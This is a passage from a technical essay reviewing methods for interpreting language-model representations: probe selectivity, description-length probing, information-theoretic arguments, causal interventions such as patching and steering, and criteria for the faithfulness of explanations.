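| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
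| One hidden layer of only 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The deeper probes scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task, but more than 20 points higher at memorising random tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not consistently help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did help, with almost no loss of accuracy.

On the harder task of finding the word to which each word attaches in the syntax tree, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0%. But the hidden-layer probe scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang left open whether the extra accuracy was meaningful, since some information about syntax trees may be available only to a nonlinear probe.

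Selectivity also changed Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on an untrained network. By accuracy alone, the second layer was barely better than the untrained network. But its selectivity was 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on part-of-speech information.

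A random tag depends only on the word, so it is easy to learn from a vector that makes the word easy to identify. This is a problem for control tasks, because accuracy on them then depends on the vector as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method on similar grounds. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

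The best control depends on which shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early positions succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.

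The measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes scored higher than their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes therefore detected something that distinguished states at the same position.

### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much effort a probe needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice has to send Bob the labels in as short a message as possible. If both already had the same trained probe, sending a label would take $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave that label. That is 1 bit if $p$ is 0.5, and about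 0.015 bits if $p$ is 0.99.

Bob has no trained probe, however, so the message has to include the cost of getting him one. In the online code, Alice sends the first $t_1$ of the $n$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

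$\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, $x$ is the vectors and $y$ is the labels. The first block was 0.1% of the data, and the blocks grew until they covered all of it. If the vectors show a clear pattern, a probe can learn it from few examples, and most of the later labels take few bits to send.

The alternative, a variational code, includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Like the VAE objective, its formula combines a term for how well the data fit with a KL penalty, which here applies to weights that differ from a prior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes these as the two standard ways to compute code lengths for deep networks.

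Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors without context. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
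| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags were less than six points apart, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, which would make its selectivity negative. The real tags still had a much shorter code, because the probe needed fewer examples to learn them. The variational code gave similar results, and code length stayed stable across ten probe settings, so a researcher need not search for a suitably weak probe.

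### The data-processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers were wrong to look for weak probes. In their view, the best probe for measuring how much information a hidden state holds about a property is the most accurate one available.

They start from a formal definition of the amount of information. Let $T$ be the property, such as a word's part of speech, and $R$ the word's hidden state. The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the hidden state, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the reduction:

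$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Nobody knows the true $H(T\mid R)$, but a probe's average loss on new data, which estimates its cross-entropy $H_q(T\mid R)$, can never in expectation be smaller. So a probe gives a lower bound on the information:

$$I(T;R)\;\ge\;H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

The better the probe predicts, the closer the bound comes to the true value, so using a weak probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, Hewitt and Liang are wrong to treat "the vector encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task" as alternatives, because a probe can learn the task from the vector only if the vector contains the information.

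The next step uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem which holds that no computation on a variable can add information about something else. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$ and nothing else, so

$$I(T;S)\;\ge\;I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$$

The hidden states cannot tell anyone more about syntax than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences ever produce the same hidden states. This is plausible because hidden states are points in a continuous space with far more room than there are sentences, if one ignores the limited precision of computers. Under this assumption, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the hidden states. Applying the same theorem to that reverse computation gives

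$$I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))\;\ge\;I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big)=I(T;S)$$

Together, the two inequalities mean that a sentence and its hidden states contain the same amount of information about any linguistic property. A perfect probe would therefore measure something about the language, not about BERT. The argument also applies to an untrained network with random weights, as long as it gives different sentences different vectors.

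This conclusion applies less well to the latent variables of a VAE. The program draws them at random from a distribution, so the sentence usually cannot be recovered exactly from one drawn value. A variable such as $z_1$ still cannot contain more information about the subject than the sentence does, but it can contain much less, and after posterior collapse it contains none. So for a VAE, it still makes sense to ask how much information a variable contains, as well as how easy that information is to extract.

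Pimentel and colleagues also ran experiments in eleven languages with the best probes they could train. Their baseline was fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. Uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was initially 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and the probe on fastText to 0.39, so BERT's advantage was only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

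In Turkish, the estimated information about parts of speech was 0.13 bits lower for BERT than for fastText. In theory, BERT's hidden states cannot contain less of this information, because they also identify the word, so a perfect probe could look up its fastText vector. The estimate was lower because the probes were imperfect and the training data were finite. Even the strongest available probes were therefore partly measuring how difficult the information was to extract.

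The baseline replaces the vectors, while Hewitt and Liang's control task replaces the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two are equivalent if the control is randomised. Pimentel and colleagues still objected to the design of Hewitt and Liang's control. The ideal probe for a control task would be a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data and assigns the most common tag to new words. Preferring selective probes therefore favours those that memorise badly, even though memorisation is part of knowing a language.

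By this argument, probes of ordinary hidden states can measure only how easily information can be extracted. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original for anyone who can work out the key, but a reader with little time can use only the original. A network's later layers are similarly limited, because they have a fixed amount of computation for extracting the information they use. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers who favoured simple probes were thinking of ease of extraction. They do not define it themselves, and they warn against measuring it by the number of layers in a probe, since one hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough.

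Description length seems to me the best of these methods because it counts both the probe's errors and the effort needed to extract the information. The result still depends on the kind of probe and how it is trained. A short code shows that the information is in a convenient form, but not whether the model uses it.

Probes can also find where in a vector the information is, which the data-processing argument does not address. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) looked for the numbers in multilingual BERT's 768-number vectors that best predict a grammatical property. Training a probe for every combination of numbers would require $2^{768}$ probes, and even adding one number at a time until there were 50 would require 37,893. They instead trained a single probe on random subsets so that it would work with any subset. Across 29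 pairs of language and property, covering six languages, they found that some properties take up more of the vector than others, and that languages often share the same positions for a property, especially for grammatical number and gender.

### When the causes of the text are known

Another weakness of part-of-speech experiments is that nobody knows exactly what factors produced the English text. Jin and Rinard (2024) avoided this problem in *Latent Causal Probing* by generating the text themselves, so they knew the latent variables behind it.

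Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters, from scratch, on a million short programs that move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each training example showed the grid at the start and at the end, followed by the 6 to 10 actions that connected them. The text never showed the states in between, though knowing them would help a model predict the next action. They used probes on the model's vectors to predict the robot's position, its direction, and whether it was facing a rock in these hidden states. For the probing data, they replaced the final grid with a second copy of the initial one.

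Even if the model's vectors recorded only the actions, a probe might learn the rules of the grid and use them to compute where the robot was. To separate the probe's contribution from the model's, Jin and Rinard invented an alternative world in which "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. They ran the same programs under these rules and trained a second probe to predict the resulting states from the same vectors. The two sets of rules are equally complex, so if the probes were computing the states from recorded actions, both should be equally accurate.

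Let $\mathrm{acc}(M,M')$ be the accuracy when the model learned from text about world $M$ and the probe predicts states in world $M'$. Ideally, one would retrain the model on text about the alternative world and check whether it then became worse at representing the real one. Jin and Rinard show that this is unnecessary if the alternative is a valid baseline, which requires $\mathrm{acc}(M',M')\ge\mathrm{acc}(M,M)$ and $\mathrm{acc}(M,M')\ge\mathrm{acc}(M',M)$. They argue that the two worlds are symmetric from the model's point of view, so both conditions hold. If the probe does better on the real states than on the alternative ones, then

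$$\mathrm{acc}(M,M)\;>\;\mathrm{acc}(M,M')\;\ge\;\mathrm{acc}(M',M)$$

The outer terms show that a model trained on the wrong world would have given a lower score on the real states. Some of the original score must therefore come from what the model learned.

By the end of training, linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers were all more accurate on the original world than on the alternative one, but the difference was much smaller than the accuracy itself. For states after 6 to 10 actions, which the model had seen as final states of other programs, a probe with two hidden layers scored about 51%, 15 points more than on the alternative world. For states after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions, it scored about 58%, but this was only 7 points more than on the alternative world, so it could predict about 51% of the states in a world the model had never read about. Comparing only the raw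 scores would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the model represented these unfamiliar steps better.

Linear probes did worst on every measure, which supports using deeper probes when a good control is available. Such a control may be hard to choose. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "turn right" and "turn left", the difference fell to about zero. They explain that the robot's path is then usually a mirror image of the original, so the two sets of labels are too similar. They count one positive result from a valid baseline as sufficient evidence and do not count a null result as evidence against the model. This follows from their proof, but it makes the method better at confirming that a model learned something than at showing that it did not.

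The method also needs a plausible alternative world. Jin and Rinard ask what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb, and concede that their technique may not apply to such properties. The same problem arises for the subject of a sentence, so this method, the cleanest control for probes, cannot be used for the variable $z_1$.

### Predicting the vector from its properties

For natural text, a more practical problem is that properties occur together. In the earlier example, a probe could guess that the subject was "a man" from a variable that encoded only a guitar. Shen and colleagues address this by reversing the prediction. Their encoding probe takes several known properties and uses a linear regression to reconstruct the model's vector from them. They measure the share of the vector's variance that the regression fails to explain:

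$$UV=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}$$

$SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared errors in the reconstruction, and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total squared variation of the vectors around their mean. The researcher then removes one property and fits the regression again. If the unexplained share, $SS_{\text{res}}/SS_{\text{tot}}$, rises, that property explains variation that the others do not. For $z_1$, the researcher would test whether adding the subject improves the reconstruction when the regression already includes the verb and the object.

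An encoding probe can give very different results from an ordinary probe. In wav2vec2, a transformer for speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged over the classes. But removing the speaker's identity from the encoding probe worsened its predictions less than removing information about speech sounds. When Shen and colleagues trained the model further to identify speakers, its top layers came to encode almost nothing else. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from those layers with some success, although the sounds explained a negligible part of the vectors.

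Shen and colleagues also used the method to test whether probes for syntax merely detect the words. In BERT, removing either the syntactic properties or the word vectors raised the unexplained share, and removing the word vectors raised it more. They conclude that BERT encodes syntactic information that word identity cannot explain. I am less certain than they are, because their syntactic properties include the word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT receives position as part of its input, so some of the effect attributed to syntax may be an effect of position.

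The ranking of properties also depends on how the researcher describes them. A detailed set of measurements will normally explain more than a single label. A property that accounts for little of the variance may still be important, because a network can amplify a small component of a vector. I agree with the paper that the encoding probe complements ordinary probes.

### Sensitivity to nuisance features

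*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows with a simple calculation why no accuracy score can rule out that a probe also measures a correlated property. Let $T$ be 1 when a restaurant review praises the service and 0 when it does not, and define $N$ the same way for the food. One probe outputs $T$, and another outputs $T+0.5N$. Reviews that praise the service score at least 1 on the second probe, and all others score at most 0.5. Both probes therefore separate the reviews perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, although only the first measures service alone.

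To find out how often this happens, Klein trained many linear probes on hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. He then edited the texts so that only the nuisance feature $N$ changed, and measured how far the probe's score moved as a fraction of the average score gap between the two classes of $T$. A value of 0 means no net change, and 1 means that the edit moved the score as much as a change in the target property would.

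In the main experiments, the target and the nuisance agreed in 90% of the training examples. For Qwen on restaurant reviews, rewriting only the comments about food moved the "service" score by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between the classes, among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies, changing the person's gender moved the score by 0.09 to 0.42 of the gap. In a fourth of the settings, where the nuisance was a negation word in a product review, the score moved by only 0.03 to 0.12 of the gap for all the accurate probes.

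A probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of its nuisance sensitivity. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting, so in some settings more accurate probes tended to be more sensitive to nuisance variables.

The main cause was the probe's training data. Reviewers refer to themselves in 66% of negative product reviews and 68% of positive ones, so self-reference is almost unrelated to their opinion. But when Klein selected training examples in which the two were correlated, the probes for negative sentiment became more sensitive to first-person words than to negations. With balanced training data, most of the systematic effect disappeared, although individual scores for restaurant reviews still changed when the comments about food changed.

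To reduce a probe's reliance on a nuisance variable, researchers can balance the training data and test the probe on examples where the target and the nuisance disagree. Klein also tried removing the nuisance direction from the vectors before training. When he included these probes among the candidates and selected by performance on the disagreeing examples, average sensitivity to the nuisance for Qwen on restaurant reviews fell from 0.69 to 0.34, while AUROC fell by only 0.007.

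All of these remedies require someone to think of the nuisance first and label it. The edits were also imperfect. Klein relied on two language models to judge them, and the models accepted only 41% of the food edits to restaurant reviews. He limits his claim to what a probe's score tracks in the text, because none of his experiments altered a hidden state to see what the model would do.

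## The case for intervening on the variable, and what a changed output shows

Other researchers ask for a step that Klein left out, which is to change the variable. They hold that a claim about what a variable encodes must predict the effect of that change. If $z_1$ encodes the subject of a sentence, a new value of $z_1$ should produce a new subject, and a researcher who knows where the value came from should be able to predict which one.

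The reasoning is the same as for randomised trials in medicine. A probe can exploit whatever tends to accompany the subject in ordinary sentences, but redrawing $z_1$ at random breaks those links, so any systematic difference in the output must come from the change in $z_1$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and altering the parts of a language model, call such interventions the gold standard for locating what causes a behaviour. They write the effect of setting an internal quantity $o$ to a new value $\tilde o$ as

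$$\Delta F(o)=F\big(do(o\leftarrow\tilde o)\big)-F(o)$$

$F$ is a number that summarises the output, such as the probability of a particular word. The *do* means the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for an input that produces it. The three common methods differ mainly in how they choose $\tilde o$.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component by setting it to zero, or to its average over many inputs, while the later layers compute as usual. The researcher records $F$ with and without the ablation. If $F$ drops sharply, that output depended on the component.

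Activation patching replaces the component with the value it had on another input. Felhi's swaps of $z_1$ between two sentences were a simple case. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to find where a model retrieves facts such as the location of the Space Needle:

1. Run the model on a prompt about the Space Needle and save all its hidden states. The model predicts "Seattle".
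2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state, at one layer and one position, to its saved value.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

Meng and colleagues found that restoration worked in early layers at the words "Space Needle" and in later attention layers at the last word of the prompt. They concluded that the model retrieves the fact at the first of these places and moves it to the second. The search takes a lot of compute because each state needs its own run, and a model with 32 layers and a ten-token prompt has 320 states.

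Steering adds a direction to a hidden state without replacing the rest of it. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, used it to change what happens in stories. They trained linear probes to predict, at the end of one event, whether the next would be "social", meaning that it changes relations between characters. The probe's weights $w$ gave them a direction:

$$v=\frac{w\oslash\sigma}{\lVert w\oslash\sigma\rVert},\qquad x\leftarrow x+\alpha v$$

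Here $\sigma$ holds the scale of each number in the hidden state $x$, $\oslash$ divides number by number, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They added $\alpha v$ at one layer, at the last word of the prompt and every later step. They then had another language model count the social events in the finished stories, without telling it which ones they had steered. Other stories received $-\alpha v$, no steering, or a random vector of equal size at right angles to $v$. They included the random vector because any large disturbance might change a story.

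In OLMo-3.1-32B, steering in one direction raised the share of social events and steering in the other lowered it, though the writing got somewhat worse. Steering had no comparable effect in a pilot on Gemma-4-31B with 30 stories per condition, although the next event was about as easy to decode from that model. A successful probe therefore did not guarantee that steering would work. Gemma may still use the information, since steering at another layer or in another direction might have worked.

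### When nothing changes

Suppose that $z_1$ and $z_3$ both store the subject of "A woman is talking on a train". Each variable scores every candidate subject, and the decoder takes the larger of each candidate's two scores and writes the candidate with the highest. Both variables give "a woman" a 5. A researcher redraws $z_1$, which now gives "a man" a 3 and every other candidate a 0. The sentence stays the same because $z_3$ still gives "a woman" a 5. Redrawing only $z_3$ also changes nothing, because $z_1$ still gives "a woman" a 5. The subject changes only when the researcher redraws both variables, so testing one at a time would suggest that neither encodes the subject.

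*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the same problem for explanations of credit decisions. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty and an applicant has both, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to matter. Another example in the paper shows the opposite error. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Correcting either one removes the whole 4, so adding the separate effects gives 8.

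Testing variables in groups solves this problem when there are few groups to test. Eight latent variables form 28 pairs and 255 groups of any size, which is manageable, but the 320 hidden states in the earlier example form about 51,000 pairs alone. The researcher can run fewer tests by reversing the experiment, keeping $z_1$ and redrawing everything else. If the woman remains in the output much more often than when the researcher redraws all the variables, then $z_1$ carries information about the subject that the decoder can use, whether or not $z_3$ carries it too.

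An intervention can leave the subject unchanged even when the variable encodes it. Resampling the variable may produce the same subject again. If "a man" is the subject of 30% of sentences, two independent draws will both give "a man" 9% of the time, so even a variable with complete control over the subject would change it in at most 91% of pairs. The intervention may also have been too weak to alter what the variable encodes.

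### When too much changes

In Felhi's example, redrawing the verb variable also changed the object from a couch to a grassy field. Such co-adaptation produces a false positive if a changed object is taken as proof that the variable encodes objects. The variable does affect the object, but that effect may come through the verb, because the decoder writes "running" first and then has to continue a sentence about running.

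To separate the routes, the researcher can redraw the verb variable but force the decoder to write "sitting" anyway. If the couch now stays in the output, the variable affected it only through the written verb. If the couch still disappears, the variable might store part of the object, or the decoder might be matching the object to the verb encoded in the variable instead of the written one.

Patching can help with that ambiguity. Take two source sentences with the same verb but different objects, say "a man is playing the guitar" and "a man is playing the drums", and copy the verb variable from each into the same third sentence. If the variable encodes only the verb, both copies should produce the same object, whatever it is. If the first tends to bring a guitar and the second drums, the variable also carries information about the object. (The sources should be as alike as possible in other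 respects, since "playing" a guitar and "playing" with a dog are arguably different verbs.)

This experiment tests which object appears when the verb variable is redrawn, as well as whether the object changes. Many hypotheses predict that the object will change some of the time, but few predict which object will replace it. Felhi's decoder score doesn't measure what the new words are, so it leaves out the most useful part of his own swap experiments.

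### States the model never produces

An intervention may set the variable to a value that the model would never compute on its own. The model's response to that value may not reflect how it handles ordinary sentences.

A VAE suits this kind of intervention fairly well, because a draw from its prior resembles the inputs its decoder was trained on. Setting a variable to zero is riskier, even though zero is the centre of the prior. A random draw of 192 numbers from a standard normal distribution nearly always has a length near 14, the square root of 192, so a vector of zeros is unlike almost anything the decoder received in training.

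Steering can push hidden states far outside their normal range. Jung and colleagues measured steering strength in standard deviations of the hidden states along their direction, and reported the intended shifts at strengths of 16 and 32. An ordinary hidden state would hardly ever lie 16 standard deviations from the average. The shifts show that the direction can control the stories, but they are weaker evidence that OLMo uses the direction to plan events without steering.

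Subspace patching raises a subtler version of this problem. The researcher copies only a hidden state's component along one direction, rather than the whole state, hoping to change one property and nothing else. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can activate what they call a dormant parallel pathway, making the model behave as if a property had changed.

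An invented hidden state of three numbers shows how this could work. The first number, $a$, is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the model uses it. The second, $b$, always equals $a$, but later layers don't use it. The third, $c$, is zero on every normal input, but it would affect later layers if it weren't. The output is $a+2c$, and a positive output produces a plural verb.

We can now patch along the direction halfway between $b$ and $c$, copying from a plural sentence into a singular one. The singular state is $(-1,-1,0)$ and the plural state is $(1,1,0)$. Matching their components along this direction adds 1 to both $b$ and $c$, which gives $(-1,0,1)$. The output changes from −1 to 1, its value in the plural sentence, and the verb becomes plural. But $a$, the only number that determines the verb in normal use, has not changed. Patching $b$ alone would not change the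 output, because later layers don't use it, and neither would patching $c$ alone, because it is zero in both sentences. Patching along the combined direction works only because it uses the difference in $b$ between the sentences to change $c$, which does affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues called such cases interpretability illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves regard as sound. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

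The first objection is plausible. A direction that an algorithm finds by training will almost always contain parts that later layers ignore, so having such a part cannot disqualify it. The problem in the example is that the patch gives $c$ a value it never normally has, which a researcher can check for by comparing patched states with ordinary ones. The two sides also disagree less than the titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues asked what further evidence would show that a patched subspace is faithful, rather than rejecting subspace patching. Wu and colleagues credited Makelov and colleagues' examples with moving the field forward.

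### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention is useful evidence only if it changed the intended property and left the others alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects in BERT. The test sentences had a blank for the verb, as in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the property that should stay the same was the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys").

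They first trained probes to guide the interventions. Then they trained separate validation probes on different sentences, in which the two properties were independent, to judge the results. If $\delta$ is the distance between two probability distributions, the scores are

$$C=1-\delta(\hat P_{\text{target}},P^*_{\text{target}}),\qquad S=1-\frac{\delta(\hat P_{\text{other}},P_{\text{other}})}{m},\qquad R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

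Completeness, $C$, compares the validation probe's prediction after the intervention, $\hat P$, with the intended prediction, $P^*$. Selectivity, $S$, measures how little the prediction for the other property changed relative to the largest possible change, $m$. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different quantity. Reliability, $R$, is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing has low reliability despite perfect selectivity.

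Suppose the researcher tries to make "boy" plural. The validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The probe's probability that "keys" is plural also falls, from 0.95 to 0.76. That is a fifth of the largest possible shift, so selectivity is 0.8 and reliability is about 0.85.

The table gives the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

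| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Pushes the state across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Alters the state to change a nonlinear probe's answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | As above, with a stronger search | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | As above, in repeated small steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Deletes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
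| RLACE | Deletes the smallest subspace it can | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both completeness and selectivity, and stronger settings usually increased completeness but reduced selectivity. The three methods based on nonlinear probes were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. A method chosen for its performance in the last layer would therefore have been a poor choice for most of the network.

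INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers, so the large gap between them must come from INLP deleting a property where AlterRep replaces it. Canby and colleagues suspect that deletion is the problem. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence, but every English noun has a number, so no real sentence corresponds to a state with number deleted. The validation probes were never trained on such states, so their outputs there may be unreliable. The low completeness of the deletion methods could therefore be partly a measurement error.

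More reliable interventions generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. BERT normally chose the right form 98.6% of the time, and under most settings of AlterRep its accuracy fell almost to zero. This drop could mean that BERT uses the subject's number, but the altered direction may instead encode the verb form BERT is about to write, with the subject having affected that choice in earlier layers. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations because the subject and verb have the same number in a grammatical sentence, and the intervention was at the blank in the last layer, just before BERT picks a word.

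*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies very similar measures to the larger Llama-3-8B and to Pythia-70M. It reports perfect completeness for its own method, HDMI, and better reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most of its grammatical tests. The trade-off that Canby and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to the methods available to them. Both papers still rely on probes to decide whether an intervention worked, which weakens the claim that intervention can replace probing. If a validation probe measures a property incorrectly, the assessment of the intervention will be wrong too.

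Two properties are also very few. Mueller, Lee and colleagues generated sentences labelled for four properties in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025): voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They worked mainly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the state from that list. Researchers call these numbers features and hope that each stands for one concept.

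By the usual correlational measures, the features looked well separated. Most predicted only one concept, though each concept was spread over several features. A probe generally needed about ten features to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that best matched each concept, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and used a probe on the model's last layer to see which concepts changed.

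The target concept usually moved as intended, but other concepts moved too. Selectivity here is the effect on the target divided by the summed effects on the values of all the other concepts, so a score of 1 means the two are equal. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across two models, three kinds of autoencoder and two levels of correlation in the training data. These scores can make the side effects look worse than they are, because the sum covers perhaps seven to nine other values. At a score of 0.3, the target still moved two or three times as far as the average other value. The best individual features scored higher, some above 1.

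Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. Yet each feature affected several concepts, so showing that two components act independently does not show that each controls only one concept. Because each pair combined features for different concepts, the experiment provides little evidence about redundancy between features that share a concept. The sentences also came from an artificial grammar, and the steering used five times the highest normal value, again well outside the usual range.

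Klein found a similar gap when he edited texts instead of hidden states. His most accurate probes for service in restaurant reviews all responded strongly when he changed the comments about service, by 0.84 to 1.19 times the difference between the classes. Their responses to changed comments about food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. It is therefore not enough to check that an intervention on the target has the expected effect, because bad measures can also pass that test.

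### Criteria of faithfulness

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build several of these requirements into a definition. An explanation assigns scores to parts of the input or to internal variables. It is faithful, relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, which requires the scores to predict what each intervention will do:

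$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat\Delta\ell_y|\le\xi$$

$\Delta\ell_y$ is the observed change in the model's raw score for an output word $y$, and $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the change the explanation predicts before anyone runs the altered model. The second condition, validity, requires the interventions to be of a kind that the model's training supports. Blanking out a word is valid for a model that learned by filling in blanks. Changing an internal variable is valid if the new value stays within the variable's normal range.

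Under this definition, a probe's accuracy is not evidence of faithfulness, because it doesn't predict the effects of interventions. Pushing a hidden state by 16 standard deviations would fail validity unless training had included such pushes. Madsen and colleagues conclude that designers should train models to be explainable from the start, and give their own model, Steerling-8B, as an example. Just before its output, Steerling-8B passes information through named concept variables. Their contributions to each word's score add up exactly, so the predicted and actual effects of intervening on them must agree.

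That guarantee covers the score of one word at a time. Co-adaptation happens over several words, so knowing the exact contributions to "running" would not be enough to predict the grassy field. An explanation can also predict every effect of changing a variable and still mislead readers if the variable's label is wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Calling $z_1$ "the subject" could mislead in the same way, even if interventions on it work well.

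Fixing the interventions still leaves a choice of what to ask of them. Shanklin and colleagues compare criteria for explanations that score or select parts of an input. Comprehensiveness asks how far the model's score falls when one removes the selected parts, and sufficiency asks how far it falls when one keeps only those parts. Infidelity asks how badly the explanation's numbers predict the effects of individual changes. They construct a model with four input features and a full score of 20, where removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations of the same output then compete:

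| Two features ranked highest | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping only its top two features leaves a score of just 1 out of 20. Measurement error can't account for these results, because the model is fully known and every number is exact.

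Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria differ because "faithful" means accurate, and an explanation can be accurate only about a definite claim. A list of important features could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the purpose of the explanation has to determine which. Their analysis covers explanations in terms of inputs, but the same ambiguity affects latent variables. In the example with two copies of the subject, "$z_1$ encodes the subject" is false if it means that changing $z_1$ alone changes the subject, but true if it means that $z_1$ is enough to preserve the subject when everything else changes. Researchers who disagree about $z_1$ may have run the same model correctly but tested different claims.

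## Whether attention weights track what drives the output

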